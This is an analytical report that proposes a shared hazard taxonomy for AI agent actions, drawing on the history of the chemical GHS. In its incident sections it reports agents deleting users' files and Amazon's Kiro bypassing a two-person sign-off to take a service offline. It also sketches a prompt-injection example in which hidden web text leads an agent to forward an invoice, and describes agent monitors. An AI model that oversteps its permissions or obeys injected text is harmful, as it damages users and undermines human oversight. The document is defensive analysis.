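# Shared Hazard Taxonomies for AI Agent Actions: Lessons from Chemical Classification

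## AI agents, their actions and the classification of hazards

A hazard taxonomy for AI agent actions is a shared scheme for stating what kind of harm an action can do and how severe it can be. AI agents send emails, delete files, move money and change who may open a document. Each company that builds them decides which of these actions are dangerous, without a common scheme. Chemical makers and importers worked under a similar patchwork of national rules until countries began to adopt a shared classification in the 2000s. That classification offers a precedent with two decades of practice.

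AI agents differ in how they handle even a simple action such as deleting a file. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude Cowork, its agent for general work on a user's files and apps, needs the user to select "Allow" before it permanently deletes anything, whatever the permission mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking when in its Auto preset. A few protected subfolders are off limits, but OpenAI lists no exception for commands that delete, so Codex can delete a file elsewhere in the folder without asking. Codex does ask before it deletes the same file through an outside tool that the tool's maker has marked as destructive.

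Anthropic's products also differ from one another. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several modes for Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's permissions guide for Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, lists permanent deletion among the actions the agent may never take.

| Product and setting | What happens when the agent tries to delete a user's file |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, any mode | It asks the user |
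| Claude Code, Manual mode | It asks the user |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits mode | It deletes files in the working folder unasked, critical locations aside |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A second model reviews the command and by default blocks irreversible destruction of files older than the session |
| Claude in Chrome | It may not delete the file permanently |
| Codex, Auto preset | It deletes files in the working folder unasked |

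In a terminal, Anthropic's customers normally start in auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans and in Manual mode on Enterprise plans.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) manually tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found the same inconsistency with email. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action tied to a permission, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without any approval. They also found that Cowork's deletion prompt covers a whole folder, and that users cannot revoke that permission within the app once they have granted it.

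Some of this spread is defensible. OpenAI recommends the Auto preset for folders under version control, where users can often recover deleted files, and read-only access for other folders. Cowork works in whatever folders the user connects, many of which will have no version history. The two companies may well agree on how bad an unrecoverable deletion is, but an outsider can't tell because neither describes the hazard separately from its response. A shared taxonomy would standardize the description of the action and let each company decide how its product responds.

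### Agents, tool calls, vendors and MCP

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on a language model that directs its own process and tool use. How much independence a system needs to count as an agent matters little for classifying its actions. In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. Michael and Roesner use nearly the same definition.

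A tool is a function that the agent can call, and a tool call is one request to it, including its arguments. For example, a call might consist of the name `delete_file` and the location of the file. The arguments can matter more than the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports, including one of a coding agent that deleted a Mac user's entire home directory by adding a slash to a cleanup command. Coding agents also have a shell, a single tool that runs any command the agent writes, so the tool's name is almost no guide to what a call will do.

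A single deletion by an AI agent can involve three vendors, which supply the model, the agent application and the tool. Each vendor grades danger in its own terms. Anthropic's guide to Cowork divides tools into those that read and those that write. OpenAI offers an automatic reviewer for Codex that sorts actions into low, medium, high and critical risk. In Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, a model judges each tool call as safe or risky. Translating one of these schemes into another requires working through the actions one by one.

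The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard that connects agent applications to tools made by other companies. The program offering the tools is the server, and the agent application is the client. The server lists its tools, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, and the client forwards the call, asks the user, or refuses. In a typical case described on the MCP blog, a user wants old files cleaned up, the agent chooses `delete_file`, and the client shows a dialog listing the files to be deleted. Servers can attach hints about how a tool behaves, but the client has no guarantee that they are true.

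### Classes, categories and criteria

A hazard taxonomy uses stated rules to sort substances or actions into named groups according to their hazards. A hazard is the capacity to cause harm, regardless of the circumstances of use. A hazard class is a kind of hazard, such as flammable liquid, and a hazard category is a grade of severity within one class. The criterion is the test used to decide which category applies.

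A flammable liquid's hazard category depends on its initial boiling point and its flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite. The EU's thresholds divide these liquids into three categories, with Category 1 the most severe. They appear in REACHOnline's *Classification criteria*, an online copy of the legal text.

| Category | Flash point | Initial boiling point | Example |
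|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 23 °C | 35 °C or lower | diethyl ether |
| 2 | below 23 °C | above 35 °C | ethanol |
| 3 | 23 °C to 60 °C | no limit | turpentine |

Ethanol's flammability category depends on two temperatures, its flash point and initial boiling point, rather than on anyone's opinion about whether it is "very" flammable. Under REACHOnline's *Additional Classification Considerations*, a supplier may take these temperatures from tests, the literature or calculation, but must test if no data exist. The flash point must come from a closed-cup method, which keeps the liquid in a covered vessel. An open vessel tends to give a higher reading, so without this rule two laboratories could put the same liquid in different categories. The EU does make some exceptions, such as letting suppliers treat diesel, gas oils and light heating oils as Category 3 up to a flash point of 75 °C.

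These thresholds come from the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), which provides shared criteria for classifying chemicals, along with labels and safety data sheets to inform the people who handle them. A UN committee approved the first version in December 2002, when one country could classify a chemical as flammable and another might not. A new edition comes out every two years, and the tenth has 17 chapters on physical hazards, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards. The GHS is not binding unless governments write it into their own law, and some adopt more of it than others. Government of Canada's *Hazardous Products Regulations* (2015) have the same thresholds as the EU for Categories 1 and 2. But the UN definition, in UNECE's *Flammable liquids* (2023), covers any liquid with a flash point up to 93 °C,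 so a solvent that flashes at 80 °C is a flammable liquid under the UN text but not under the EU's.

A taxonomy of agent actions would need the same parts. "Disclosure to outsiders" could be a hazard class, and its categories might separate a message to one recipient from a post on the open web. The criterion is the hardest part to define, because two people must be able to check it and agree on the result. Whether the recipient's account belongs to the user's organisation would probably be a usable criterion, but "sensitive content" would not be one unless someone first defined "sensitive".

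### Who would use a shared taxonomy

Client developers have to decide which tool calls justify interrupting the user. If they interrupt too often, people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of a user who approved repeated forced deletions of configuration files without looking at the prompts. Another user asked for human-readable warning labels on destructive commands, much like those on chemicals. If each tool came with a hazard class and category, a client could display such a label even for a server its developers had never seen.

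Users' limits on agents seem to depend on the kind of action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% of root access, which gives full control of the machine. Only 23.4% said so of deletion. Many may have been thinking of recoverable deletions, since developers keep much of their work under version control, but the survey's wording also covers permanent ones. The kind of action is not the only factor. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorted eight situations into "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". The situations varied both what the agent did and what the user had requested, and included a message to a person the user had named and a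 public post nobody had asked for. A taxonomy can supply terms for the action, but information about what was requested has to come from the user.

Businesses that set policy for their staff's use of agents now write it command by command. OpenAI keeps a rule file for its own engineers that lets Codex view and list code changes on GitHub without approval, and that blocks dangerous commands or sends them for review. Such a file fits only one product, and matching on the text of a command is fragile. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, points out that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning with `rm -rf`, which forces the deletion of a folder, does not stop the same deletion inside a script. A business would rather forbid the effect, in terms that apply across vendors' agents, but someone would still have to work out which calls have that effect.

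The problem arises when evaluators test whether agents ask for approval at the right moments. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives models a written policy and checks whether they act or ask. They acted when the policy required approval in just 2 of 600 cases. When the policy allowed them to act, they were right only 73.5% of the time, though the gap varied by task. The benchmark uses its own policies and list of actions that need approval. A second benchmark with a different list could produce a different rate for the same model, and readers could not tell whether the model or the list caused the difference.

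People who record incidents need to know when two cases are alike. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus during a page-numbering job. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That July, OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports of Codex deleting files. Most often, the model was setting up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake, usually with full access on and the protections off, according to Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026). News reports describe both as "AI deletes files". A useful record would put them in one class and note separately whether a copy survived.

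To price cover for agent mistakes, insurers would need records of losses by kind of action across many products. Regulators need definitions that outlast any one product. EU chemical law attaches duties to a hazard class and category, so legislators don't have to name every flammable liquid. A rule that a person must confirm certain payments or deletions would need similarly general categories of action.

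### Six running examples

Six ordinary actions can serve as test cases for a taxonomy, provided the facts of each stay fixed.

1. Searching a mailbox. The agent looks through the user's email for an invoice. It changes nothing, but it reads private messages and whatever strangers have sent.
2. Editing a private file that has version history. Only the user can open the file, and the storage service keeps the earlier versions.
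3. Deleting a file that has no version history. The file exists in one place, with no backup and no recycle bin.
4. Emailing an outside address. The message goes to someone outside the user's organisation, and the user cannot call it back.
5. Sending a bank transfer. Money leaves the user's account for an account that someone else controls.
6. Giving an outside account access to a document. The agent changes a sharing setting and the document stays where it is. The user can withdraw the access later, though not any copy the other person has made.

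The edit and the deletion both change a file, but only the edit preserves the old content. The email and the sharing change both let an outsider see something, the email by sending a copy and the sharing change by opening access to the original. The danger of the search may depend on what other tools the agent has, even though it looks like the mildest of the six actions. The MCP developers give a very similar tool, `search_emails`, as an example of this. Anthropic's division into read and write tools separates the search from the other five, so an edit that anyone can undo is in the same group as a bank transfer.

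## How national chemical classifications diverged and were harmonized

Before the GHS, a supplier could test a chemical once and still have to give different warnings in different countries. Governments mostly agreed on how to measure a hazard such as acute toxicity, which is the harm from a single dose or a short exposure, but they set different cutoffs for classifying the results.

### One substance, three classifications

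The usual measure of acute toxicity is the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Toxicologists give it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a lower number means a stronger poison. If a substance has an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg, a 250-gram rat that swallows about 64 milligrams of it has an even chance of dying.

The European scale had three levels for acute toxicity and the US workplace scale had two, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Classification and Labeling Systems for Chemicals* (2011). Both scales used the LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals. For swallowed substances, the EU scale used "very toxic" up to 25 mg/kg, "toxic" up to 200 and "harmful" up to 2,000. The US scale used "highly toxic" up to 50 mg/kg and "toxic" up to 500. A substance with an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg was therefore "harmful" in the EU and "toxic" in US workplaces. The Globally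 Harmonized System (GHS) places it in Category 3, which runs from 50 to 300 mg/kg and carries the label "Toxic if swallowed".

The European cutoffs were fairly typical. In *The international validation study of the acute toxic class method (oral)*, Schlede, Mischke and colleagues (1995) evaluated an animal test that used only three fixed doses (25, 200 and 2,000 mg/kg). They considered these doses generally sufficient to place a substance in the toxicity classes of most international systems of the time.

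Flammable liquids had the same problem on a smaller scale. The European Commission's *General Classification and Labelling Requirements for Dangerous Substances and Preparations*, an annex to the old EU directive, set the boundary between "highly flammable" and "flammable" at a flash point of 21 °C and the upper limit for "flammable" at 55 °C. The EU's present thresholds, which follow the GHS, are 23 °C and 60 °C. A liquid with a flash point of 58 °C therefore had no flammability classification under the old rules but is now in Category 3.

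Agencies within one country could disagree too. In the United States, separate bodies regulated workplaces, transport, consumer products and pesticides. The US State Department's 1997 notice, *International Harmonization of Chemical Safety and Health Information*, says that a chemical could count as flammable on an American truck but not in an American factory. It also mentions chemicals that counted as carcinogenic in the United States but not in the EU. A company selling one product in the United States, Canada and the EU generally needed at least three sets of labels and data sheets. According to *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling*, some multinationals estimated that their products were subject to more than 100 different hazard communication rules worldwide.

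Some countries differed in what they measured as well as in where they set the thresholds between hazard classes. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a Japanese law that classified substances by how readily they break down and how readily they build up in living things. The Soviet-led trade bloc used workplace exposure standards as one of its hazard criteria. Changing thresholds alone could not have reconciled these schemes with the EU's.

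### From the 1983 US standard to adoption in 2002

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) argued for internationally agreed standards when it issued its first Hazard Communication Standard in November 1983. It said they would make warnings more widely recognisable, avoid technical barriers to trade and remove duplicate requirements. It also promised to keep comparing its rules with those evolving abroad. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (2012), the rule that later aligned the US standard with the GHS, quotes these points from the 1983 preamble.

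The transport sector had largely solved the problem already. A UN committee of experts on the transport of dangerous goods, created in 1953, had published its first recommendations in 1956, and many countries wrote them into their transport law. But the committee concentrated on physical hazards and acute poisoning, and left out slow harms such as cancer, because drivers and dock workers mostly face accidents and brief exposures.

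Work on a general system began at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. In June 1989, its annual conference adopted a resolution, presented by India's government, calling for an estimate of the work needed to harmonize the rules for chemicals at work. The ILO's *Proposed Harmonisation of Chemical Hazard Communication in the Globally Harmonised System* (2001) traces the project to this request.

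In a 1992 publication, the ILO identified four major systems that any agreement would have to reconcile: those of the United States, Canada and the EU, and the UN transport scheme. The negotiators also looked at other countries' rules, but they used these four as the basis for their work. This choice probably made the job much easier, since it limited the role of the schemes whose methods differed most.

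In June 1992 governments at the UN Conference on Environment and Development, the "Earth Summit", turned the ILO's project into a global commitment. Chapter 19 of Agenda 21, the action plan they adopted, stated that a harmonized classification and compatible labelling system "should be available, if feasible, by the year 2000". A coordinating group of governments, international organizations, industry and labour then managed the work, with OSHA in the chair. It assigned the technical work to three bodies:

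- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines laboratories already used, took health and environmental hazards, and later mixtures.
- The UN transport experts, together with the ILO, took physical hazards such as flammability. They started from the existing transport definitions and adjusted them for workplaces and consumers.
- The ILO took labels and safety data sheets.

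US agencies argued in a 1992 policy paper that criteria should come before warnings, and the work roughly followed that order. The ILO did not set up its working group on labels until March 1998. Its members were still using "hazard class", "hazard level" and "hazard category" for the same thing, and had to define their terms before they could continue.

The OECD's *Harmonised Integrated Classification System for Human Health and Environmental Hazards* (2001) describes how its advisory group handled each hazard. The group first analysed the existing systems, including the scientific basis for their criteria, and then drafted a common proposal. If members still disagreed about a criterion after discussion, the group wrote the rival versions into the draft as alternatives, so the disagreement did not have to hold up the rest. The final proposal went to a joint meeting of the OECD's chemicals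 committees for approval.

The work took longer than planned. In 1997 the State Department expected the OECD to finish the health and environmental criteria in early 1998. The OECD endorsed most of them in November 1998 but did not endorse the last of the criteria for mixtures until June 2001. By then the UN had created a new sub-committee to receive the system. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals* (2001) lists the OECD's criteria on the agenda of the sub-committee's first session, in July 2001. The coordinating group completed the whole system in 2001, and the sub-committee's parent committee approved it at a session on 11–13 December 2002, two years after the Agenda 21 target and thirteen after India's resolution.

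### The ground rules

The most important principle the coordinating group adopted early in the process was that harmonization should not reduce the protection of workers, consumers, the public or the environment. Without it, every government would have been accused of sacrificing safety to make exporting easier. The group also adopted the principle that all existing systems would have to change, so no party could expect the others to adopt its rules unchanged.

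The US agencies' 1992 paper went further and proposed using the most cautious existing approach as a guide. For example, one system set the upper limit of its most severe category for acute oral toxicity at 25 mg/kg, while two others set it at 50. The agencies favoured 50 because it covers more chemicals. The GHS has a cutoff at 50 and none at 25. The drawback of such a rule is that it makes warnings easier to add than to remove, including warnings that do little good.

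Another principle was that regulators had to accept validated data from the earlier systems, so nobody had to retest a chemical just because the categories had changed. This saved companies a great deal of money and spared many animals. It worked well for the LD50 because the result is a number, so a classifier in 2003 could use a value of 257 mg/kg that a laboratory had measured in 1985.

It worked less well for tests that gave only a range. Suppose a fixed-dose test had placed a substance's LD50 between 200 and 2,000 mg/kg. That range was enough to classify the substance as harmful in the EU, but not to determine whether its LD50 was above or below the new cut-off of 300 mg/kg. The OECD had to revise its test guideline *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), first adopted in 1992, partly because the newly agreed cut-offs differed from those in the original.

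The negotiators also allowed classifiers to use any scientifically sound and validated test method for health and environmental hazards, provided it produces mutually acceptable data. The United Nations text calls these criteria "test method neutral". Sometimes results must be converted. Under the OECD scheme, a classifier can convert the result of an old one-hour inhalation test to the standard four-hour equivalent by dividing it by two for gases and vapours, or by four for dusts and mists. The criteria for physical hazards, however, depend on particular tests, such as the closed-cup method for flash points.

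Finally, the negotiators left risk management out of the GHS, which does not set exposure limits for workers, specify packaging or restrict the use of any chemical. Two governments could agree that a substance belonged in Category 3 while one banned it from shops and the other allowed it with a warning. The GHS also does not cover labels on medicines, food additives and cosmetics at the point where people intentionally take them in, but it does cover the same substances where workers handle them. In the State Department's example of a nurse mixing cancer drugs, the patient gets the prescribed dose under the drug regulator's rules, while workplace rules on chemicals protect the nurse.

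I think this last limit did as much as any to make agreement possible.

 Governments had to agree on how poisonous a substance was, and each kept control over what to do about it.

### How five categories absorbed the rival cut-offs

The acute-toxicity scale shows what the ground rules produced. The table compares the old EU and US workplace scales for swallowed substances with the GHS scale. The GHS cut-offs come from the OECD text, and the label wording comes from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's guide *Assigning hazard categories*.

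| Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Old EU scale | Old US workplace scale | GHS category and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | Very toxic | Highly toxic | 1, Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 5, up to 25 | Very toxic | Highly toxic | 2, Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 25, up to 50 | Toxic | Highly toxic | 2, Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 50, up to 200 | Toxic | Toxic | 3, Toxic if swallowed |
| Over 200, up to 300 | Harmful | Toxic | 3, Toxic if swallowed |
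| Over 300, up to 500 | Harmful | Toxic | 4, Harmful if swallowed |
| Over 500, up to 2,000 | Harmful | No level | 4, Harmful if swallowed |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | No level | No level | 5, May be harmful if swallowed |

The EU dropped its cutoffs at 25 and 200 mg/kg and kept the one at 2,000. Every substance that changed level moved to a more severe one, so European protection did not fall. The example at 257 mg/kg went from harmful to toxic. Suppliers had to put stronger warnings on products whose chemistry had not changed. Where EU law attached duties to a level of toxicity, legislators also had to decide whether those duties should apply to substances that had moved into that level.

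The United States kept its cutoff at 50 mg/kg and gave up the one at 500 mg/kg. Substances between 300 and 500 mg/kg dropped from "toxic" to "harmful", a milder word than American workers had seen before. In exchange, the scale also covered substances between 500 and 2,000 mg/kg, which the old workplace scale had left out. If negotiators had chosen the most cautious option at every cutoff, "toxic" would have extended to 500 mg/kg. They seem to have applied the rule against lowering protection to the scale as a whole.

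The 300 mg/kg cutoff looks like a compromise between 200 and 500. The OECD explains the reasons for Categories 1 and 5 in some detail but gives no toxicological argument for 300. Such an argument would be hard to find, since a substance at 290 mg/kg is barely different from one at 310. There has to be a cutoff somewhere, and the main benefit of this one is that everyone uses it.

Categories 1 and 5 met needs that only some authorities had. The cut-off at 5 mg/kg came mainly from transport, where the most poisonous goods go in a separate packing group. The EU and US workplace scales had no line there, so adding one split their top level in two. Category 5 covers substances of low toxicity that might still endanger vulnerable people. The US agencies had raised a similar concern in 1992, noting that consumer rules might need a broader definition of toxicity than workplace rules to protect children.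 The OECD discouraged new animal tests in the Category 5 range, so classifiers would rely mostly on existing evidence.

Authorities could, within limits, leave out categories they did not need. The transport scheme, for example, did not label substances above 300 mg/kg, according to the ILO draft. But authorities could not change the cut-offs between categories. The OECD text states that using different cut-offs for any purpose would be "contrary to harmonisation". Governments could therefore use different parts of the scale, and each category would still mean the same thing wherever it was used.

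### What agent vendors share with the governments of 1992

AI agent vendors also use several schemes with similar aims but incompatible grades. No vendor is likely to accept a shared scheme that forces it to weaken its safeguards. The chemical ground rules suggest that vendors wouldn't have to, as long as the taxonomy covers only how actions are described.

The vendors lack a common measurement. Officials in Brussels and Washington disagreed about whether 257 mg/kg was "toxic", but they both used the same measurement. A "high" from OpenAI's reviewer for Codex or a "risky" from Mistral's coding agent is not based on any such number. In this respect the vendors are closer to the countries whose methods differed than to the four systems the ILO picked. They would have to agree on what to observe before debating cut-offs.

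It may be possible to write hazard criteria for agent actions from scratch. For some health and environmental hazards, the existing chemical systems had no criteria, and the OECD group wrote its own. Some useful facts about an agent's action are also much easier to get than an LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals. For example, a developer can check whether a storage service keeps old versions of a file.

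Vendors also have no equivalent of the decades of published test results that chemical regulators could reuse. They could start building one now by recording the details of what agents do, much as chemical test results recorded measured LD50 values. If a record shows that an agent deleted a particular file with no backup or earlier version, vendors can reclassify the action whenever the categories change, which they couldn't do if the record contained only the label "high risk".

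In 1992, governments had an international mandate, a deadline and organizations with staff to do the work. They also had exporters who were paying for three sets of labels and wanted to stop. The burden of incompatible agent schemes probably falls more on users, businesses and evaluators than on vendors, which gives vendors less reason to hurry. But vendors may have less time than the governments did, because a software update can change what an agent's tool does overnight, while a chemical's flash point stayed the same through thirteen years of negotiation.

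## What is being classified: hazard, risk, cause and harm

A "high" rating from OpenAI's reviewer for Codex could mean that an action can do a lot of damage, that damage is likely in this folder, that the agent seems to have misread its instructions, or that a web page has tricked the agent. The governments that wrote the GHS faced a similar choice about what to grade, and they decided to grade only hazard.

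### Why the GHS covers hazard and leaves out risk

The United Nations text gives the formula hazard × exposure = risk, where exposure is contact between the chemical and people or the environment. Reducing either factor reduces the risk. Ethanol is in the same hazard category whether it is in a sealed drum or an open tray beside a stove, but the open tray is much riskier. The formula is not meant for calculation, since flammability and time spent near a stove have no common units.

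Likelihood matters only after a supplier has classified a chemical. An authority may then consider how probable harm is when it decides what information a product should carry, and the GHS has an annex on labelling consumer products by the likelihood of injury. The UN text leaves such decisions to national authorities because they are "best placed" to choose methods of assessing and managing risk. They can find out whether local workshops have ventilation, or whether households keep the product under the sink. An international committee can agree on a chemical's flash point, which is the same in every country, but it can't assess these local conditions.

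### Does the same division work for agent actions?

The case for a hazard-only taxonomy of agent actions depends on three premises: that people can describe an action's effects apart from its context, that vendors can agree on effects more easily than on acceptable risk, and that users can add the context themselves. The six running examples give some reason to doubt all three.

| Action | Effect | Fact that can change the effect | Context left to the user's side |
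|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a mailbox | The agent now holds the text of the messages it found | Which folders the search covers | How private the messages are |
| Editing a file with version history | The content changes and the old version survives | How long the service keeps versions | Whether anyone needs the file today |
| Deleting a file without version history | The content is gone | Whether another copy exists | What the file was worth |
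| Emailing an outside address | An outsider has the text | Whether the address really is outside | Who the recipient is |
| Sending a bank transfer | Money moves to someone else's account | Who controls that account | Whether the user owes the money |
| Giving an outside account access | An outsider can open the document | Whether the access includes editing | Whether the outsider is a client or a stranger |

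The bank transfer fits the first premise best, because the money moves the same way whether the payment is rent or fraud. Deletion fits less well, because the command `delete_file` has one effect on a disk with no backup and another on a service that keeps old versions.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this kind of dependence in *Can You Undo It?*, which grades agent actions by how far someone can undo them. They checked some of the assumptions behind their grades on files, databases and browsers. In one test, an agent edited a text file and another writer then added to it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the old text but erased the later writer's work. A merge kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. They had also provisionally graded a commit in Git, the version-control program, as exactly reversible, but the documented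 undo command did not restore a merge that had been pending in the repository.

These results suggest dividing "context" into two parts. One is the state of the target, such as whether the storage service keeps versions or whether an address belongs to the user's organisation, which a program can often look up before the call. The other is meaning and value, such as whether the user owed the money or cared about the file. The first premise holds if a taxonomy counts state as part of the action and excludes meaning and value. Even then, the classification describes only the moment of the call, because a program cannot look up later changes, such as a colleague's edits to the file.

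The evidence for the second premise is indirect. In January 2025 the US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop on agent tools with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reports that participants found seven ways to classify tools, including by function, access and risk, and did not settle on one. NIST noted that a risk-based taxonomy would depend on the conditions of deployment. It then published two sample taxonomies, one that sorts tools by what they enable a model to do and another that sorts them by whether they can write as well as read and whether their surroundings are trusted. Neither grades risk, which is at least consistent with the premise.

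Some evidence also suggests that people agree on simple descriptions of tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had a language model classify 177,436 MCP tools as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing data) or action (changing something outside the agent). Fourteen human validators labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.7. It was only 0.3 for a vaguer distinction, whether a server gives access to a narrow or a general environment. But choosing among three broad labels is much easier than assigning a hazard class, and nobody in the study rated acceptable risk, so the study can't show that people agree more easily on effects than on acceptable risk.

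I find a simpler argument for the second premise more convincing. Two vendors who disagree about whether a tool leaves a recoverable copy can find out by running it, but no such test will settle whether an agent should delete files without asking. Vendors may still have commercial reasons to dispute an unflattering label, as chemical manufacturers do, but an outsider can check the disputed fact.

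Model vendors often can't see the context at all, which supports the third premise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. A group of calls that executed cryptocurrency trades autonomously averaged 2.2, not far above the 1.7 average for a group that sent meeting reminders. The low score may be right, because the trades may have been simulated. Anthropic can't determine whether they were, but the customer who runs the trading agent knows.

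But the person using the agent may know less than the premise requires. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent and had no chance to add context. From 695 incidents, the paper concludes that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is configured. "Users" in the third premise therefore has to include whoever sets up the deployment.

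The mailbox search is the worst case for this premise, because a user can't warn the agent about a malicious instruction in an email they haven't read. A label on the search tool could at least state that the tool brings in text written by strangers, which affects the agent rather than the mailbox.

### Titanium dioxide and hazards that depend on form

Chemical regulators have also had trouble separating a hazard from its circumstances. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper and toys. In 2016 France's food and occupational health agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. A year later the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency backed a weaker classification, suspected carcinogen. The European Commission adopted the weaker classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no more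 than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued.

The EU's General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide in November 2022 on two grounds, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). One concerned the main study behind the classification. The committee had to check that the lungs in that study weren't so full of particles that the result was meaningless. It used the density of single particles in its calculation. But titanium dioxide particles tend to clump, and the clumps are less dense and take up more room, so the lungs may have been fuller than the committee calculated.

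The other ground was about the meaning of hazard. EU law allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property of causing cancer, and the General Court read "intrinsic" literally, to mean a property that a substance has "in and of itself". On that reading, the danger from titanium dioxide was not intrinsic, because it arose only from particles of a certain form, size and quantity, and only once they had overloaded the lungs.

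France and the Commission appealed and lost on 1 August 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. That was enough to uphold the annulment, so the judges did not examine the central dispute, over "intrinsic", which remained unresolved nine years after the French proposal.

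There are good arguments both for and against treating the hazard of titanium dioxide dust as an intrinsic property. The General Court pointed out that other poorly soluble particles of low toxicity have the same effect, which suggests that the hazard belongs to fine dust in general rather than to titanium dioxide in particular. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the higher court, thought that an intrinsic property must also cover hazards that come from a substance's form or physical state. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2025) supports classification as a precaution, although scientists still disagree about whether the tumours seen in rats could occur in people. It also notes that EU law never defines "intrinsic property". The United Nations text allows the broader reading because classification refers "principally" to intrinsic properties, and a footnote adds that classifiers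 must sometimes consider others, such as physical state.

The maker of a file tool could argue, as the General Court did, that the tool only sends a delete command and the loss is permanent because of the user's disk. A taxonomy that covered only what a tool does in itself would have to put deletion with version history and deletion without it in the same class, which would make the class nearly useless.

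The Commission's approach of naming the hazardous form in the classification seems better, even though this classification failed in court. The share of small particles in a powder is a measurable property of the product, regardless of who handles it, whereas the amount of dust a worker breathes in is exposure. For agents, the hazard could similarly include the fact that the storage keeps no earlier version of a file, but not the file's value.

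Quantity is harder to place, as it was for titanium dioxide. An email to one outsider and the same email to 10,000 differ only in the number of recipients, but that number is in the call's arguments, so it could reasonably count as form. The total across a month of calls looks more like exposure. Whoever writes a taxonomy should record how it treats quantity before a vendor with something to lose raises the question.

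### Source, failure, effect and harm

Agent taxonomies often mix hazard with cause as well as with risk. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden text telling it to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address, and it complies. Four things in this story could each get a label:

- The source is the hidden text.
- The failure is that the agent treated words on a web page as an instruction from its user.
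- The effect is that an outsider has the invoice.
- The harm is whatever follows: a competitor may learn the user's prices, or nothing may happen.

Suppose instead that there was no hidden text and the agent got a client's address wrong. The source and the failure are different, but the effect is the same. An investigator needs to know the cause because the two cases need different repairs. When client software decides whether to allow the call, the harm has not happened yet, and the software may be unable to detect whether hidden text prompted the call. But it can check whether the address is outside the organisation, so the effect is the natural thing for a hazard taxonomy to classify.

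*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes close to this separation. It describes models that monitor agents for unsafe behaviour and a taxonomy that gives each unsafe case three labels: the source of the risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm. The eight sources include indirect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads). Failure modes include flawed planning and improper tool use. The ten harms include financial loss and damage to public services.

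The Shanghai researchers designed their taxonomy in response to flat lists, which put every entry at the same level. In their example, a list has separate entries for prompt injection and unauthorized access. Prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access can result from it, so one event can fit both entries. Annotators then have to choose a label arbitrarily, and counts of each type mean little. With separate dimensions, an annotator can record both the source and the result.

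The researchers are not quite consistent about their example, however. In one passage they treat unauthorized access as a real-world harm, and in another as a way that risk shows up in the agent's behaviour. They also list disclosure as a failure mode and include it in their definition of privacy harm. I suspect the cause is the missing fourth dimension. An outsider's new access to a document is an effect, the lack of permission for it is a failure, and any damage that follows is a harm. Without a separate place for effects, the researchers classify them as failures or harms.

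AgentDoG has one failure mode for unconfirmed or over-privileged actions, whether they modify files, spend money or open sensitive resources. The harm label helps to distinguish these actions, but only by domain. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a privacy harm could be a draft the user can still discard or a disclosure that nobody can take back.

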